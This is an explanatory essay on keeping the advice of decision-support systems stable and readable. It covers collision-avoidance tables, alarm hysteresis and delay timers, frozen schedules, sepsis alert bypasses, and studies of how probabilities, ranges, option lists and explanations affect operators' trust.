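ACAS X is more an optimised system than a learned one. A computer calculates the table from a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties. However, the model of US airspace that the engineers used to measure safety comes from nine months of radar recordings. According to slides from the US regulator, the FAA, the engineers set the penalties partly by judgement and partly by an automated search, which analysts interrupt to add their preferences. The table doesn't change in flight, so aircraft with the same table give the same advice in the same situation. Europe approved the version for airliners in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL said it was still unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

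### Chattering alarms and frozen schedules

In industrial control rooms, an alarm that sounds when a tank is 90% full will chatter, or go on and off repeatedly, if the level stays near 90% and the surface ripples. Engineers use two standard remedies. With a deadband, which is a form of hysteresis, the alarm sounds at 90% but clears only below, say, 88%. A delay timer sounds the alarm only after the level has stayed above 90% for a set time, or clears it only after the level has stayed below 90% for a set time.

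In the patient example, a timer that requires two successive readings of 0.50 or more reduces the switches to 1.1 an hour, with a mean delay of 15.6 minutes after a rise to 0.52. Hysteresis does slightly better on both measures, and the difference grows in an emergency. If the true score jumps to 0.80, hysteresis triggers the call at the next reading, while the timer waits for a second one. Timers work better against large, brief errors, such as when a sensor drops out for a moment, because hysteresis would not stop a false reading of 0.80 from triggering the call.

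Factory schedules can also switch back and forth, though more slowly. A planning system that recalculates the production schedule each week from a new sales forecast may raise a product's planned output, then lower it, then raise it again, after workers have already ordered materials and set up machines. A frozen schedule forbids changes to the next few weeks of the plan. This is a holding time, and it requires the plant to keep more spare stock. Suppose each week's forecast is typically off by 100 units, independently of other weeks. If the plant can adjust every week, it needs about 165 spare units to have a 95% chance of meeting demand. If the schedule is frozen for four weeks, errors build up before the plant can respond, and it needs about 330. The spare stock only doubles because independent errors partly cancel.

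Planners can instead steady the forecast that drives the schedule, by training the forecasting model to avoid needless revisions as well as errors. The training loss for a forecast *f* might be

(1 − *w*)(*f* − actual sales)² + *w*(*f* − previous forecast)².

If the previous forecast was 100, the newest data alone would give 120, and the weight *w* on the previous forecast is 0.25, the best compromise is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 100 = 115. For a single forecast, this is the same as averaging over time. Training can do better than a fixed average only if the model learns which revisions usually last, so that it updates the forecast at once for a new contract but gives less weight to one good week. An easy way to check this is to compare the model's accuracy with that of the simple average at the same level of stability.

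### When the situation really changes

The main objection to all these rules is that they delay good advice along with bad. Averages and deadbands treat the first reading of a real decline the same way as a noisy reading. Suppressing a warranted change to preserve the operator's trust is also likely to reduce that trust, since inaccuracy usually damages trust more than inconsistency does.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how long patients stay near the threshold compared with how often they cross it. Suppose a patient stays at 0.48 for 20 hours and then rises to 0.52. Hysteresis removes about 70 switches and delays one justified call by seven minutes. If a nurse spends three minutes checking the patient after each switch, removing those switches saves about three and a half hours. Many clinicians might accept that delay for sepsis on an ordinary ward. For a patient who could stop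 breathing, seven minutes is too long, and the hospital should shorten the interval between readings before it adds any rule that slows the response.

An emergency bypass removes the delay for large changes. For example, the system could recommend a call immediately at any reading of 0.60 or more, regardless of the average or the holding time. If the true score is 0.48, ordinary noise would trigger the bypass only about once in 2,600 hours, because 0.60 is four standard deviations higher. A bypass is most important when the system uses a holding time. Without the bypass, a patient who collapses five minutes after the system withdraws a call could wait up to 25 minutes for the next one.

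Faulty sensors are the weak point of a bypass because their errors differ from normal noise. A disconnected lead can move a score from 0.48 to 0.90 in one step, and the bypass sends that score straight to the nurse. Taking another reading within a minute, or checking a different sensor, removes most of these false alarms with little delay. If a second reading isn't possible, the system should probably recommend the call anyway, since even if the patient doesn't need help, the nurse will find the loose lead.

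On a ward, the bypass can apply only to the change from "wait" to "call". The change back to "wait" still has to pass the slower test, because withdrawing a call too early is the more dangerous mistake. For aircraft, neither direction is safer, since climbing and descending are equally bad if the other aircraft does the same. The bypass therefore has to be triggered by evidence that the current plan is failing. International standards now require collision avoidance systems to monitor whether their own aircraft is complying with the advisory, and to stop assuming that it is when the measured climb or descent shows otherwise. A hospital could similarly let nurses record that they have not followed a recommendation, or that the treatment it assumed never started. Either entry should end any holding time at once.

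No bypass helps a patient who gets worse gradually. If her score rises from 0.48 to 0.52 over two hours, it never comes near 0.60, so she still faces the full delay. Before adopting a rule, a hospital should therefore replay it on the records of patients who deteriorated and look at the longest delays as well as the average. With the hysteresis thresholds above, the mean delay is 13.5 minutes, but one in ten patients whose true score rises to 0.52 would wait 30 minutes or more.

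## What should the operator see when options are close or advice has changed?

Hysteresis and similar rules affect when the advice switches. Designers can also change what the nurse sees when a score is near the threshold, so that she can tell a close case from a clear one. The table compares four displays, again with a threshold of 0.50 and a patient who scores 0.49, then 0.51. The last two displays treat any score from 0.45 up to 0.55 as close. The final column counts only direct changes between "call" and "wait", for a true score of 0.48 with the same noise as before.

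| Display | At 0.49 | At 0.51 | Direct reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Wait" | "Call" | 4.5 an hour |
| Recommendation with a probability | "Wait (49% risk)" | "Call (51% risk)" | 4.5 an hour |
| Short list when options are close | "Call now" or "recheck in ten minutes" | The same list | One in 27 hours |
| No recommendation when options are close | "Close to threshold: examine the patient" | The same message | One in 27 hours |

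Adding a probability does not stop the flips, but it shows the nurse that the risk moved by only two points. The list and the withheld recommendation remove nearly all direct reversals. The screen still changes about 3.4 times an hour because noise often carries the score below 0.45, the lower edge of the band around the threshold, and back. Widening the band to run from 0.40 to 0.60 cuts this to one change in 11 hours.

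A wide band can delay a needed recommendation. If the true score rises to 0.52, a plain threshold recommends the call after 6.7 minutes on average. The nurse waits about 32 minutes for a definite "call" with the narrower band and about 22 hours with the wider one. Withholding a recommendation is therefore safe only if the message shown instead prompts her to do something. The Stanford comparison suggests that patients near the threshold benefited from an alert, so a blank screen would probably be the worst choice for them.

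The display should also make clear that "51% risk" is the patient's chance of deteriorating, not the chance that the advice will last. If missed emergencies are harmful enough to justify a 10% threshold, the nurse may see "Call (11% risk)" and think the system has made a mistake. Showing the threshold next to the risk would avoid this.

### Do probabilities protect trust?

*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) tested whether showing a probability reduces the loss of trust when a forecast changes. In this later experiment from Joslyn's group, 398 psychology students played the school-closing game for 130 rounds, with forecasts based on a real storm in the eastern United States in February 2017. All of them saw the predicted snowfall, and half also saw the chance of six inches or more. Burgeno adjusted some of the forecasts so that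 these probabilities were reliable. For example, six inches or more fell after three of the ten Tuesday forecasts that put the chance at about 30%.

Revisions slightly raised the students' trust instead of lowering it. Each extra inch between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised those odds by 15%. Students who saw probabilities had 20% lower odds of a lower rating than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1% to 35%). With probabilities, each inch of revision cut the odds by 10% rather than 4%, and each inch of error raised them by 14% rather than 17%.

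Revisions had lowered trust in all three of the group's earlier experiments. This experiment may have differed partly because only 21 of the 66 revised forecasts crossed the six-inch threshold, so most revisions were not flips. Burgeno offers two other possible reasons, that a revision warned students to expect an error or that it started a trend the outcome then confirmed. The evidence for a confirmed trend is weak, because the dissertation counts 40 rising forecasts in one place and 62 in another, and Tuesday's forecasts were on average 0.9 inches too high. Larger revisions also tended to come with heavier predicted snowfall, which the analysis of trust did not adjust for. The experiment is good evidence that updating a forecast need not reduce trust, but weak evidence that reversing a recommendation would raise it.

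Burgeno and Joslyn had already given probabilities to half of the students in the first of their 2020 experiments, and found no effect. The probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but six inches or more fell half of the time at every level, so students gained nothing by paying attention to the differences between them. Burgeno thinks this unreliability removed the benefit of seeing probabilities, although she had not expected students to notice it in so few rounds.

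Her explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The later one had 130 rounds instead of 24 and used probabilities from 0% to 100%. It also collected many more ratings, so it could detect smaller effects than the first. An experiment that varied only the reliability of the probabilities would test her explanation.

Reliable probabilities also improved decisions by an average of 0.06 points a round, or about 8 points over 130 rounds, worth roughly 25 cents to the student. The effect may be larger where the stakes are higher. Before relying on such probabilities, a hospital should check its records to see whether about 30% of the patients rated at 30% risk deteriorated.

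### Ranges and bands

A display can also show a range of likely values. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave drivers for ride and delivery apps a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Of the 51 drivers who started, 33 completed all seven days. Each saw one of four displays: an average for the week, an average for each day, a range from a bad week to a good one, or the same range in more cautious wording ("on average … a driver following this schedule will earn").

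Ranges raised drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. Daily figures and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. On the first day, drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated rated their trust about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than other drivers did. In the researchers' statistical model, this gap closed by about the fifth day, perhaps partly because some dissatisfied drivers had left.

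These results are tentative because only about 13 drivers saw each display. The measure of reliance is also rough. Chen and colleagues counted drivers who missed the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, but some may have forgotten to fill it in. The study also didn't test instability, because the estimates were fixed averages of past earnings and the drivers never saw advice fluctuate with new data.

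Hospital staff reacted less favourably to an uncertainty band. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used a prototype that forecast how many nurses each shift would need. Everyone tried three displays: a plain line, a line inside a shaded band, and the line and band with a record of past forecasts. Average confidence in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 with the plain line, 3.94 with the band and 4.44 with the band and record. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between displays.

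Many participants misread the band. A wider band meant a more uncertain forecast, but when asked for the most uncertain day, people often picked the day when the band was highest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on questions about uncertainty, even with a note explaining the band. They averaged at least 0.94 with every display when asked which days needed action.

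Lower confidence would be welcome if it matched a real weakness in the forecast, but it could not do so reliably here, because people misunderstood the band and the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the questions. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend simpler displays, such as coloured risk categories or a warning in words. For the nurse watching one patient, "close to the threshold" is probably easier to use than a shaded band. A coloured label, however, can switch as easily as a recommendation.

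### Lists of options

A short list seems a natural answer when two actions are nearly equal, but people may still take the first item. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to choose an alternative airport during simulated emergencies. Eight pilots used each version of the software:

- one recommended up to three airports, with the best first
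- one gave no recommendations, but flagged possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare before anything went wrong
- one flagged problems during the flight and recommended airports in the emergency
- one showed the same data with neither flags nor recommendations.

In one emergency, Hamburg airport closed and the software ranked Hanover first, but it did not account for the many other flights that would divert there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic, compared with four who had only flags, three who had both, and one who had neither. Only the difference between six and one was statistically significant. With such small groups, the difference between six and three could easily be chance.

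Listing three airports did little to make pilots look past the first. When a passenger had a heart attack and time was short, four of the eight pilots who were shown only recommendations considered just the top airport. A hurried nurse might likewise consider only the first of several near-equal options. If the system sorts them by score, noise can swap the top two, and she sees the advice change even though the list contains the same actions. Keeping close options in a fixed order, with the more cautious one always first, would prevent this.

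The flags had a similar weakness. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, and pilots who considered the wetness harmless still found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot leaned towards Hanover partly for that reason.

Supporting pilots before the emergency seemed to save time. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both flags and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, although the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.073). Many had already picked a suitable airport, and the recommendation confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues measured decision times, pilots' opinions and how often pilots overlooked what the software had left out. They did not vary how often the recommendations changed, so the study does not show whether preparation makes a changed recommendation less disruptive. Preparation may well help, because a pilot who already has a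 plan can compare the new advice with it.

GridOptions shows power-grid operators several possible actions, with evidence for and against each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in use in a transmission operator's control room. It searches for actions that score well on several goals and also differ from one another. They say that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance, but they present this as the reasoning behind the design, not as a test result, and they do not report a test of instability. A varied set could be more stable than a single recommendation, because a small change in the scores may reorder the actions without removing any, but an action near the cutoff could still appear and disappear.

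Tim Miller proposed the idea behind GridOptions in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that a system should help people test their own ideas instead of giving them an answer to accept or reject. If the nurse is inclined to wait, such a system might show that the patient's breathing is normal, which supports waiting, and that blood pressure has fallen, which counts against it. A small change in the score then alters one piece of evidence instead of the whole message. Miller did not test this idea experimentally in the paper. When he described both kinds of adviser at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one that always gives an answer. The pilots were more divided; 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

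Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. A dispatcher planning tomorrow's grid may have that time, but a nurse who gets a new score every five minutes does not. She would need a simple display by default, with the evidence available when a patient is close to the threshold.

### Saying why the advice changed

When a recommendation does flip, a notice can state what changed in the input and what would change the advice back. For a score that adds up weighted readings, the calculation is simple. Suppose systolic pressure and heart rate each have a range of 200 units, a fall across the whole range of pressure adds 0.6 to the score, and a fall across the whole range of heart rate subtracts 0.4. Pressure falls from 120 to 112 and heart rate from 82 to 80. The score then changes by

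0.6 × 8/200 − 0.4 × 2/200 = 0.024 − 0.004 = 0.020,

which takes it from 0.49 to 0.51. The notice could read: "Now recommends a call because systolic pressure fell from 120 to 112. Will recommend waiting again at 116 or above." The nurse can see that the new advice depends on a difference of 4 millimetres, which a badly fitted cuff could produce. She takes the pressure again by hand, gets 118, and the advice returns to "wait". If she gets 111, she has better grounds for calling.

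Telling the operator which measurement to repeat may matter more than giving a reason. In the scheduling study, participants also reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with short explanations and once without. They accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.50 on average) as without (4.44), but with explanations the share of time they spent looking at the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers suspect that the explanations reassured participants and replaced some of their own checking. A notice that gives only a reason, such as "because blood pressure fell", could likewise reassure a nurse who ought to be checking the cuff.

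Explanations can also be unstable. In the scheduling prototype, the explanation for a suggestion is based on whichever problem the change would reduce most. Suppose moving one nurse reduces the penalty for overstaffing by 3.0 and the penalty for broken rest rules by 2.9. A slight change in the forecast can reverse that order, so the stated reason changes while the suggestion stays the same. A planner might then doubt a sound suggestion. Listing both reasons when they are close avoids this, and at least one explanation in the prototype did list two.

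With more complicated models, the explanation for a change in advice can also depend on the order in which the software updates the inputs. Suppose a network raises its score only when breathing has quickened and blood pressure has fallen. If the software updates the breathing rate first, the score doesn't move until it updates the pressure, so it attributes the whole change to pressure. If it updates the pressure first, it attributes the whole change to breathing. Both explanations fit the model's behaviour, so two tools, or two runs of a tool that picks the order at random, can give the nurse different reasons for the same change in advice. The instructions for changing the advice back can vary too, because restoring either reading would be enough.

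A hospital can measure this with the same pairs of cases it uses for the flip rate, by counting how often the main reason changes when the recommendation stays the same. If 950 of 1,000 pairs keep their recommendation, but 190 of those 950 give a different main reason, the flip rate is 5%. The main reason, however, changes in 20% of the pairs that keep their recommendation. Notices based on such reasons would add to the instability the nurse sees.

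### Which changes should interrupt the nurse?

Showing every change adds work. With a plain threshold and a three-minute check after each flip, three patients like the one in the table take up 40 minutes of nursing time every hour, nearly all of it spent on flips caused by noise.

But hiding small changes can be dangerous. If the screen shows only "wait", a patient whose score has climbed from 0.20 to 0.48 looks the same as one who has stayed at 0.20 all day, so the nurse has no reason to visit the first patient sooner.

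Designers can avoid much of this conflict by separating what the screen shows from what interrupts the nurse. A small line showing the last few hours of scores and the threshold can stay on the screen, and the scheduling study suggests that a plain line is easier to read than one with a band. The system can then reserve sounds and messages for changes that last or are large enough to need an immediate response. It should still record every flip so that staff can investigate afterwards and the hospital can count them.

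A system that hides small changes can also hide a gradual decline, depending on which earlier score it uses for comparison. Suppose a patient's averaged score rises by 0.005 at each reading, from 0.42 to 0.48 within an hour, and the system hides any change of less than 0.02. If it compares each score with the previous one, it hides every step of the patient's decline. If it compares each score with the last one the nurse saw, it notifies her after 20 minutes.
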